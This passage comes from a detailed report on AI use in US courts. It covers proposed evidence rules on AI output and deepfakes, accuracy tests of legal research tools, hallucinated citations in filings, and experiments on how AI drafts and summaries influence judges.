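The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated" was far too broad. The exception was also unclear, and the American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, pointed out that the committee's examples ranged from a mercury thermometer, which is hardly a machine, to a Google Maps result. Other critics feared that the rule would invite lawyers to offer AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that lawyers can already do this.

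The opponents were an unusual mixture. Nagdeman (2026), testifying for consumer lawyers, thought Rule 702 was enough for now. Washington Legal Foundation's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), from a group that promotes free enterprise, urged the committee to reject the rule. The Justice Department also opposed it. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said trial judges could already demand an expert and the problem had not yet appeared in court. Owens said federal defenders were already seeing it. Each side's sense of urgency matched its interests, since the rule would often require prosecutors to prove a tool reliable, which would benefit defenders.

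In May 2026 the committee settled on a redraft that replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", dropped the exception for instruments and required advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system worked, though in exceptional cases convincing validation tests might be enough. The committee borrowed a 2020 statute's definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Taken alone, that definition would cover a spam filter. Shapiro noted that her department used a different one.

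The other draft, Rule 901(c), dealt with deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or documents that pass for real ones. At present, a witness who recognises the people in a video may be enough to get it before a jury. Under the draft, a party who called the video fake would first have to produce evidence that could support that claim. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the video was more likely than not genuine.

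Members of the committee disagreed about whether this was needed. In a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research agency, only 15 of 931 federal trial judges had dealt with a deepfake challenge. Some members said courts had always coped with forgeries, and Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, asked why AI fakes alone deserved a special procedure. Shapiro wondered how anyone could produce evidence that a video was fake if nobody could detect the fake. Furman worried instead that a defendant might produce such evidence simply by swearing he was not the man in the video.

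The committee postponed both drafts to an autumn discussion with technologists and lawyers. LCJ, a group that lobbies on civil procedure, described the October symposium in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* as a test of whether either rule was necessary. Furman had told the committee that the deepfake rule could not take effect before December 2028 even if it went out for comment that summer, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put Rule 707 more than three years away. According to Law360's November report, concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI slowed the project.

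Rules for judges can mostly avoid the delay, because the Judicial Conference can set policy for judges and staff without sending it to the Supreme Court and Congress. New York took a similar shortcut. Defining AI is still a problem. Neals found that even his citation-checking software contained AI, and a policy with the committee's definition would presumably cover the ranking of results in an ordinary Westlaw search. A policy limited to generative AI would be easier to follow, but it would miss older tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

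Under draft Rule 707, a party would have had to prove that an AI analysis of phone records was reliable before a jury could hear it, yet a judge can read an AI summary of the same records in chambers without showing that it is reliable. Rodriguez would no doubt reply that a summary is a working aid, like a clerk's memo, and not evidence. That distinction holds only if the judge goes back to the records.

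### Rules for lawyers, and Schlegel's objection

Lawyers already work under binding rules that courts and state bars enforce. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, a person who signs a filing certifies that existing law, or a non-frivolous argument, supports it. Judges can sanction lawyers and self-represented litigants who break the rule. They can also hold a lawyer in contempt or report the lawyer to the state bar. The judges' own code of conduct calls for "appropriate action" when they have reliable information about a breach of professional rules.

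The federal judiciary does not know how often judges use these powers in response to AI errors. Conrad told Grassley that the Administrative Office had heard of such cases but did not track them nationally. It counts sanctions against lawyers only in bankruptcy courts, where a statute requires it. The judiciary is therefore deciding whether it has a problem without a national count of its own, and anyone who wants a running total has to consult Charlotin's private database.

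Some judges have issued standing orders that require lawyers to disclose AI use or certify their citations, as Judge Ellerbe does in Georgia. Others think such orders are unnecessary. The federal Fifth Circuit considered a rule on AI in court filings but dropped it in 2024. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, called that decision a "wise choice" in Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*. Maura Grossman, who later co-wrote the 2025 guidelines, agreed with him. In June 2026 the law firm Baker Botts described a federal court in Virginia that planned no AI standing orders but would sanction lawyers for invented citations.

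Schlegel's open letter to judges rests on the same view. A lawyer who cites a fake case has broken existing duties, whether a chatbot, a colleague or the lawyer made it up. On this view, a special order adds paperwork for honest lawyers and no new obligation for the others. The argument is strong as it applies to lawyers, but the existing duties have plainly not stopped them from citing fake cases. AI-specific orders may not stop them either, and nobody seems to have compared courts with and without such orders.

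Schlegel has since supported an hour of mandatory AI training. This is consistent with his letter, because a duty to check is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a chatbot can invent a case. But he is conceding that education cannot be entirely voluntary. An hour is enough to explain hallucinations and why nobody should paste a sealed filing into a free chatbot, but not to teach anyone to notice what a summary has left out.

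His argument about existing duties is much weaker for judges. They have duties too, but no opposing lawyer can ask a court to sanction them. The Georgia courts penalised Lynch and Leslie over fake citations, while Wingate's case went to another judge but he faced no sanction. Some of this difference is deliberate. A judge who feared punishment for an honest mistake might rule timidly, or in whatever way seemed least likely to bring a complaint. The usual remedy for a bad ruling is therefore an appeal, which can replace the ruling but doesn't change the habits that produced it.

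A rule about how chambers work would avoid part of this difficulty, because it would not depend on whether the judge had decided the case correctly. But someone would have to be able to check that the judge had followed it. The warning against delegating decisions is the most important line in the interim guidance and also the hardest to enforce, since nobody can inspect what a judge was thinking before she opened the chatbot. Wingate's rule about printing the cited cases is much more modest, but a chief judge could check compliance by asking to see the printouts.

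## How accurate AI tools are at legal work

In the most detailed public comparison of 2025, AI tools answered American legal research questions somewhat better than lawyers who worked without AI, though the tools scored only about 80% for accuracy. On newer tests, the leading models score close to 90% on legal reasoning tasks and about 75% on harder questions about immigration law. How much a mistake matters to a judge depends on its type.

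### Types of error

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists common AI mistakes and how to catch each one. Hicks writes for Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records. The table adapts that list to a judge's office and adds two more kinds of mistakes, missing facts and slanted sources.

| Error | Example | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A plausible name and citation with no decision behind them | Looking up the citation |
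| Real case misdescribed | A court rejected an argument, but the tool reports that it agreed | Reading the case |
| Outdated law | A decision that a higher court has since overruled | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision |
| Missing fact | A summary of a long record that omits one party's best evidence | Knowing the record |
| Slanted selection | An account of employment law that relies mostly on articles by employers' lawyers | Research that starts from the other side |

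Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, call invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem". They argue that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority behind it exists, applies in the right jurisdiction, is current, has the legal status the tool gives it, and supports the claim. A dissent, for example, is a real source but does not state the law.

The harder mistakes already reach the courts. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the federal Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law.

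### What a link to a legal database fixes

Legal AI tools reduce fabrication through retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a legal database for documents that resemble the user's question and adds their text to the prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. If someone asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the model can take the year from the database instead of relying on what it retained from training.

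This works well for *Brown*, but many legal questions have no single document that answers them. The search also tends to return text that closely resembles the question, and that text can describe the law of another state or another decade.

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. The tool returned *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the plaintiff's surname matched the judge's first name. The case was real, but another judge had written the opinion, and hardly anyone had cited it.

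In another example, the tool applied an abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case that described *Casey*, and the citator marked that case as good law because no court had overturned it. A clerk who checked only that the citation existed and had a favourable symbol would have approved the wrong standard.

A legal database also doesn't help when a summary leaves out facts, because those facts are in the case record. It can't guarantee a balanced selection of sources either, because the search still determines which few documents the model receives.

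### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the best-known test of legal AI tools in the spring of 2024. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They registered the questions before testing, so they could not choose ones they knew the tools would fail.

Eighty of the questions were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of these concerned a pedestrian charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

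The researchers scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition covers much more than invented cases. To test the scoring, another person graded 48 of the answers without seeing the original marks and agreed with those marks 85% of the time.

By this definition, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% and answered about 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but that rate is misleadingly low because it gave no complete answer to 62% of the questions. Nearly half of its complete answers contained an error. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, a general model that the researchers ran without a database.

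A quick check would have missed most of the errors. Magesh and colleagues print ten of Westlaw's errors, and in four the tool reported the opposite of what a court had decided. In another, it described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Sometimes it gave a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, so the reader had nothing to check.

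LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". After Magesh and colleagues tested its tool, the company released a new version and said, "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". The researchers think this defines "hallucination" too narrowly. A tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown* would keep that promise, even when the case was irrelevant.

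Thomson Reuters refused the researchers access to its Westlaw tool three times, so their first published results covered only one of its products, Ask Practical Law AI. The company then gave them access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated almost twice as often.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) states in the present tense that such systems hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%, citing a 2025 journal article. That article reports the 2024 test, so the rates are weak evidence about the products that judges use now.

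### Newer tests of research and reasoning

*VLAIR* (2025), by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared three legal AI tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Large law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers, and the tools answered them in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%.

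The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal tools averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. The legal tools scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT on sources.

The AI tools beat the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 points. When the lawyers won, it was by an average of nine points and usually on questions that needed context or judgment. Scores fell by 14 points on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's did not.

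This is good evidence that the tools of 2025 could compete with lawyers on research, but the size of their lead is less certain. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and lost marks for leaving out parts of the model answer, even when what they wrote was right. Some of the companies Vals AI tested are also its customers, and it let vendors withdraw before publication.

A larger problem for judges is that the Vals AI legal research report does not cover the market leaders, as *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out on the day of publication. Some vendors had agreed to a research test as part of an earlier study, but they declined to take part once Vals AI made it a separate report. Federal judges mostly use the AI in Westlaw, and there seems to be no recent independent test of it on this scale.

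The underlying models have more recent scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5 first of 149 models, with 88.56%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon 88.30%. In most LegalBench tasks, the model is given the text it needs, such as a contract clause, and has to analyse it.

The same models score lower on open questions. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology* covers 262 questions on US immigration law, written by experts who also set the marking criteria. In late October, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first with 75.44%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 72.14%. Judges do both types of work. Deciding whether a clause covers a dispute resembles a LegalBench task, while a clerk who asks for the law on an unfamiliar subject should expect accuracy closer to the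 immigration score.

Hicks also describes how Harvey, a legal AI company, tested AI-written briefs using material from Free Law Project's records. The strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points their client didn't need to concede, and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A dropped argument would be particularly harmful in a bench memo, because the judge could deny a motion without considering the best reason to grant it.

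### Summaries and citation checks

Tests of legal research are weak evidence of how well AI tools summarize documents, which the founders consider one of the safer uses. Unlike a good research answer, which has to be true, a good summary has to be faithful to the documents and include what matters in them.

In an earlier report, from February 2025, Vals AI tested AI tools on summaries, transcript analysis and chronologies. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) lists four vendors in that test, including Thomson Reuters with CoCounsel. Those products are now almost two years old.

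To measure omissions properly, someone would have to read a whole trial record and list every fact that a fair summary needs before seeing the tool's summary. That takes a long time when the record has thousands of pages, and nobody seems to have published such a test for judges' work. Courts could do it with less work by using cases they have already decided, as Michigan's Supreme Court did in its pilot, but they would also need to publish the results.

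Checking citations is easier to automate. Free Law Project's software can compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flag the ones it cannot find. It doesn't check whether a case supports the point it is cited for.

Some companies now sell AI tools for checking citations. In October 2026 AI Seer announced that its citation checker had correctly classified 88 of 90 examples from real federal court opinions, about as well as the leading models and at much lower cost. AI Seer was testing its own product, and 90 examples are too few to establish a low error rate, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. Even an imperfect checker is useful as an extra check, provided nobody in chambers uses it as a reason to skip reading the cases.

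### How small error rates add up

A low error rate per citation can still produce many faulty orders. Suppose 1% of the citations in AI-assisted drafts are wrong, and errors are independent. An order with 30 citations would then have about a 26% chance of containing at least one wrong citation, because the chance that all 30 are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

The next table includes a check before the judge signs. Its figures are based on the assumptions that one error in five is an invented case, that a lookup catches every invented case, and that a person who reads every cited case catches 95% of all errors.

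| Check | Errors left per 10,000 citations | Chance of at least one in a 30-citation order | Faulty orders in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 26% | 52 |
| Looking up every citation | 80 | 21% | 43 |
| Reading every cited case | 5 | 1.5% | 3 |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever most errors involve real cases. Looking up citations makes an order appear much safer than it is, since nearly all the protection comes from reading the cited cases.

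Real errors are probably not independent. A tool that gets one legal doctrine wrong may misdescribe five cases about it in a single court order. The same number of errors would then be concentrated in fewer orders. The errors that readers miss are not random either, since readers are most likely to overlook errors that look right.

The 17% and 33% from the Stanford test don't belong in this calculation because they are the shares of answers with at least one error, and an answer could contain many claims.

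### What the hallucination database counts

Damien Charlotin's database is the usual source for how often AI errors reach the courts. By November 2026 it contained 2,334 cases from around the world, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, the legal AI company Vaquill AI counted 2,184 cases, of which 1,492, or about two-thirds, came from the United States. Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

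Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on material that AI invented. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, but the count includes some decisions where nobody confirmed that the party had used AI. Most entries involve fake citations, and some involve other false content. A case appears only if someone noticed the error, a court discussed it in a decision, and Charlotin found the decision.

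These conditions make it impossible to derive an error rate from the total. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 955 American cases involving AI hallucinations by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, which gives about one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, warns that the count includes only errors that somebody caught. The 40 million must also include a great many cases in which nobody used AI or cited any case law. A useful rate would require the number of AI-assisted filings with citations, which nobody has.

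Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. He logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth as of 23 November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

He may be right about the direction, but some of the fall probably comes from delays in adding cases to the database. The fourth quarter was on pace for about 200 cases, barely half the third quarter's total, and the tools are unlikely to have improved that much in a few weeks. The database total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November. At most 117 of those cases could belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were late additions to earlier periods. More will presumably turn up for the autumn. A shift from inventing cases to misdescribing real ones would also lower the count, because courts are less likely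 to notice misdescriptions.

The database is about parties' filings, so it cannot show how often AI puts errors into work that judges produce themselves.

### Experiments in which models decide cases

Eric Posner, the law professor who warned judges not to "gamble" on AI, has also tested how a model would decide a case. In *Judge AI* (2025), he and Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Thirty-one US federal judges had decided the same appeal in an earlier experiment.

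The case came in four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and precedent either supported the lower court's decision or went against it. A judge who applies the law strictly should follow precedent and ignore whether the defendant is sympathetic.

Sympathy for the defendant influenced the human judges, while precedent had little effect on them. GPT-4o and law students who took part in the same experiment followed precedent and were not influenced by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

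In 2026 they repeated the exercise with a newer GPT model and a more technical question: which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. Some versions used a firm rule, such as applying the law of the place where the accident happened. Others used a looser standard that requires the judge to weigh each state's connection to the dispute. The human judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. The model made no errors under either.

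University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture by Posner, relates these experiments to an old argument between formalists and realists. Formalists think a judge should apply legal rules strictly, while realists think judges also respond to fairness and sympathy. The models behaved like formalists, and whether that makes them better judges depends partly on whether a judge ought to be a formalist or a realist.

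People mainly want consistency on a question like which state's law governs an accident. The question has a right answer, and two drivers with identical cases should both get it. The war crimes result is also a problem for defenders of human judgment, because legally irrelevant details swayed the judges. A higher court would probably have reversed an opinion that said the defendant won because he was likeable.

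But the law often requires more than consistency. In a custody dispute, the judge must decide what is best for a particular child, and in sentencing she may have discretion to show mercy. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* divides judicial fairness into several parts, starting with accuracy, and argues that some of them conflict. Posner and Saran (2025) themselves concluded in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate them.

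In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that he would object to an AI judge even if it always reached the right result. A model can at best use patterns in legal texts to predict what a good judge would decide, he argues, and a prediction is not a legal reason. A losing party is entitled to know why the law required the result, and a prediction that a good judge would probably have ruled the same way doesn't explain why.

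Models can now write a full explanation with each decision. This weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because the explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the decision. The war crimes experiment suggests that human judges sometimes rationalise too. A higher court can still test whether the written reasons are sound, whether a judge or a model wrote them.

The experiments also left out much of a judge's work. The researchers supplied a tidy set of facts, while a trial judge may have to decide which of two witnesses is lying. The lawyers' arguments did not vary, so the results don't show how a model would respond if one side had a much better lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines that problem by giving models the facts, the legal issue and opposing arguments, and asking how an American, English or Irish court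 should decide. Rodriguez encountered the problem in his own test, when the tool adopted the legal standard of the side that had filed more briefs.

Models have also done much worse on a less controlled task. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, from November 2025, gave several models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models' average scores were 72% for factual correctness and under 40% for legal reasoning. The examiners, who included experienced members of the chamber, would have disqualified one model's written judgment. One comment was that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Models have improved since then, and an exam in Polish procurement law is a severe test, but it required the models to write a judgment themselves rather than choose between two outcomes.

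A less ambitious proposal would leave the decision with the judge and use the model's consistency as a check. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that a model trained on past cases could test whether a judge's ruling is a plausible extension of the precedents it relies on. A judge swayed by a likeable defendant could then find out before publishing the ruling. But the model might also flag a judge who had good reason to depart from a bad line of cases.

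### Letting AI decide some disputes

The case for going further is strongest where people now get slow or expensive decisions, or none at all. Two small companies in a dispute over an unpaid invoice may prefer a sound answer next week to a slightly better one in two years, especially if the lawyers would cost more than the invoice. Human judges make mistakes too, so it is fair to compare an AI's decision with the one the parties would otherwise get. If experienced lawyers read AI and human decisions without knowing which were which, and consistently found the AI's better reasoned, it would be hard to justify barring everyone from choosing an AI decision.

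Arbitration is a natural place to try this. In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker, rather than a court, settle their dispute. Even Schlegel doesn't object to a chatbot here, since both sides consent.

The American Arbitration Association opened its AI arbitrator to users in November 2025. The association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes a tool limited to two-party disputes that need no witness testimony, such as a contractor's claim for unpaid work that can be decided from the contract and invoices. These limits remove several difficulties that the experiments skipped, since nobody has to judge a witness's honesty and both sides have chosen the process.

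The name overstates what the software does. *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes a system that reads the submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator then reviews. According to a fact sheet from the American Arbitration Association (2025), the AI does not decide cases on its own, and the human finalises and issues the award. This protects the parties more than an unsupervised machine would, but the human sees a proposed result before settling on one, which reverses the order that JAIC's founders recommend.

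The fact sheet advertises cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20% to 25%. It dates from October 2025, a month before the launch, so those figures cannot come from cases the service had completed. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the AI arbitrator had still not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it. The association planned to extend the service to other types of dispute later in 2026. Requiring consent makes the service easier to defend, but it also means the first users will be parties who already trust it, and their cases may be simpler than those on a judge's docket.

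## Whether a judge who uses AI still makes the decision

JAIC's founders think a judge who uses AI still decides the case, as long as she reaches a view before using AI to help draft the ruling. Critics reply that a judge forms her view gradually, as she reads a summary, chooses questions for the lawyers and works through a fluent draft, and that AI can influence her at each step. In *The AI Law Professor*, a column on the Thomson Reuters website, Martin (2026) calls an AI draft "the most seductive anchor imaginable" because it looks just like a lawyer's work.

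Braswell, one of the founders, accepts much of this. In *Invisible Judgments* (2026), she wrote that judges make dozens of "micro-judgments" before they rule, such as which filing to read first and which authority fits best. By the time a judge sits down to decide, "much of the deciding has already happened". Current AI tools make these choices in seconds and show the judge only a polished answer. She considers this far more dangerous than hallucinations, but thinks better-designed tools could help judges notice their own assumptions.

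In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) asks whether law that AI writes or substantially shapes is legitimate even if the reasoning is perfect. Experiments cannot answer that question, but they can measure how much AI sways the people who use it.

### Where a tool can influence a ruling

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A judge shows it by believing a tool's claim that a company never answered an allegation, without checking whether it did. Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on a later judgment. A judge who checks every sentence of a tool's summary can still be anchored by the way the summary presented the case. More checking helps with automation bias but not much with anchoring.

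Braswell cites an experiment in which researchers from Cornell and Vanderbilt universities found that anchoring and framing influenced 167 federal magistrate judges. In a later experiment, irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. Braswell adds that judges can sometimes correct for a bias they know about, but general awareness doesn't seem to be enough.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, attributes the two federal rulings withdrawn in 2025 to automation bias. The rulings are poor examples of it, since both judges said the drafts had reached the docket before anyone reviewed them.

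The sales manager who says her employer dismissed her because of her age is a better illustration. An AI summary of her case might open with three years of falling sales and leave her supervisor's remarks about a younger team until near the end. Every sentence could be true, but a judge who reads the summary before the briefs will first see the case as one about sales. The tool might then frame the issue as whether she performed badly. The answer would not settle her claim, because an employer can discriminate against an employee who performs badly.

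A draft puts more pressure on the judge. If it grants the company's motion in ten fluent pages, a judge who was leaning toward denying it has to throw out finished work. Automation bias matters most in the final check. In Schlegel's ten-phase routine, the tool reviews the draft just before people do, so they may already know that it found nothing wrong. Hiding the tool's report until they had finished would take almost no effort.

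Deciding first protects the judge well from being swayed by an AI draft, because she will ask for a draft that supports her decision. It protects her from being swayed by an AI summary only if she reads the record before the summary. Deciding first also anchors her to her first impression, and a tool that can argue persuasively for either result will make that impression look sound even when it isn't.

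### Experiments on people who use AI

No published experiment seems to have given judges a memo or draft written by generative AI and measured whether they ruled differently. Posner and Saran had a model decide cases on its own rather than advise a judge.

Older research covers risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of that research, concludes that these scores have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all, and that researchers know little about how judges respond to them. This tells us little about generative AI, because a judge who disagrees with a score can still read the full file, while a judge given an AI summary may read only the summary.

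The most direct measurement of automation bias in court work comes from Los Angeles, where Stanford researchers worked with the county court on a tool for checking default judgments. If someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the creditor can ask to win by default, but the court must first check that the paperwork meets certain legal requirements. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. The audit found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, such as a lawsuit filed too late.

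The researchers then trained 66 law students to do the checks and randomly divided them into two groups. One group worked unaided, while the other saw the tool's recommendation on each requirement, with supporting quotations or tables from the file. Aided students got about 94% of the requirements right, compared with 88% for unaided students, and took about a quarter less time. In 18 reviews the creditor had asked for more than its original complaint allowed. Aided students noticed this in 17 of them, and unaided students in 11.

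Students who used the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without it had judged correctly. They lost less accuracy this way than they gained from its correct advice. These questions had right answers, though, and a student could confirm a payment date by looking at the quoted line, whereas no quoted line can settle whether a supervisor's remark reveals the real reason for a dismissal.

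The best evidence on sitting judges comes from Pakistan. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The largest group, of 1,197 judges, received an AI assistant linked to Pakistani rulings and statutes, along with six lectures on how to use it. Another 180 received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and 182 took the general course without the assistant. Districts with more judges from the largest group resolved more cases, about 6% more at the median level of exposure, and their appeal rates did not rise.

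The chat logs give more evidence of who was deciding. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of the law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, judges asked the assistant to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning, or write an opinion or order with little input from them. These are shares of prompts, not of cases, and the judges may have rejected some of the answers. But that last fifth is a lot, given that all the judges had agreed to take part in a study and most had attended lectures on responsible use.

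Mehmood and colleagues did not test whether the assistant changed who won. They found no decline in the quality of written opinions, but a GPT model rated them, and its ratings agreed with those of experienced Pakistani lawyers only about 71% of the time. Appeals are also a rough measure, since many people who lose cannot afford one, and it will take years to learn how often higher courts reverse these rulings.

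How much the AI's influence matters depends on whether the AI is right. GIPA's *The evidence underneath*, a research summary, describes an experiment by Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School in which nearly 1,400 people answered reasoning puzzles. Their accuracy rose by 25 points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Judges have more training and more reason to be careful than people solving puzzles, so the effect may not be the same size for them.

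### A trial that complicates the founders' advice

Four law professors at the University of Minnesota tested whether AI weakens legal reasoning in an experiment with about 100 second- and third-year law students, described in Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* The students had 75 minutes to write a memo explaining an unfamiliar rule of property law, based on five sources. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the other used no AI. Both groups then worked without AI to answer six questions from memory and write a second memo applying the rule to new facts. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

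The first memos were 50% to 70% better with AI, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The professors had predicted that the AI group would do worse once it lost the tool, because its members would not have absorbed the material. But Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, an Indian law firm, reports that the two groups averaged 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers, and that the AI group did better on the new facts. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the AI group had started with a better account of the rule. Once the researchers allowed for that, the advantage disappeared.

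A reader of Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that nobody could have fully absorbed the sources unaided in 75 minutes. This is a good reason not to conclude that AI beats careful reading, but it weakens the case for applying the result to judges' chambers less, since work there is often just as rushed.

The revision results were less encouraging. The weakest memos gained nearly two points, while the strongest lost as many as eight. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) had already found a similar split in law exams with GPT-4. Schwarcz suspects that tired students let Gemini blur their carefully chosen wording. Chance may also explain some of the decline, because a memo that got a top score partly from a generous marker will tend to score lower the next time, and no group revised without AI for comparison.

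AI helped students when they used it at the start to understand the law, and it may have harmed good work when they used it at the end. This is awkward for the founders, because Schlegel recommends nearly the reverse, with the judge thinking first and using the tool to tidy up later. But the students were told to check Gemini's account against the sources, and the account was evidently good. Anchoring does harm when the starting point is wrong or slanted, and nobody gave the students a slanted memo to test that.

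### The law clerk comparison

The founders often compare AI to a law clerk. The comparison works well in one respect, because with either one the judge receives a memo or draft that she did not write, may absorb its assumptions and has to check it. Braswell describes how a clerk reads the record, frames the issues, builds the chronology and selects the authority, after which the clerk's thinking "dissolves into the memo". If any influence before the decision meant that the judge had not really decided, much of what clerks have long done would also take the decision away from the judge.

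*Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk*, a blog post from April 2026, explains why readers accept opinions that clerks wrote in part or in full. An appeals court issues its opinion as an institution, so it matters little which individual wrote it. Taken alone, that reasoning would also cover an AI draft that the judges had genuinely made their own.

The comparison between AI tools and law clerks is weaker when it comes to noticing issues the judge has not raised. In *The Tool Followed My Instructions. My Clerk Understood the Assignment*, Schlegel describes giving a legal AI tool a new case and detailed instructions for a neutral bench memo. The memo was careful and useful, with no obvious hallucinations. His clerk then told him she thought the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. She was right, and the tool had missed this because he had not asked about it.

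Schlegel's 2025 guide tells judges to verify jurisdiction, but only in phase 7, after they have a draft. He says he could move that step to the start, but he thinks the next case would depend on some other question that nobody had thought to ask. His clerk was experienced, however, and a recent graduate might have followed his instructions as literally as the tool did.

AI errors also spread differently from a clerk's. A clerk who misunderstands a legal doctrine usually affects one judge's work for a year or two. Lawfare, a legal affairs website, notes that one of the main options for judges is the AI built into familiar research platforms. A single mistake in such a product could reach hundreds of chambers, including those of appeals judges. Appeals judges normally had no part in the ruling they review, but if judges at both levels ask the same product for the controlling law, the second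 answer is not independent of the first. But once someone finds a shared error, the vendor can fix it for everyone.

A judge can ask a clerk why she left out a case. The clerk may give a self-serving answer, but over several months the judge learns how far to trust her. A model will also give a reason, but Worledge and colleagues note that earlier research found a model's explanation doesn't necessarily match how it reached its answer. A clerk also has a career to protect. The judge is answerable for the ruling in both cases, so the clerk's career matters mainly because it gives her a reason to prepare the memo carefully.

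### Research that tilts towards employers

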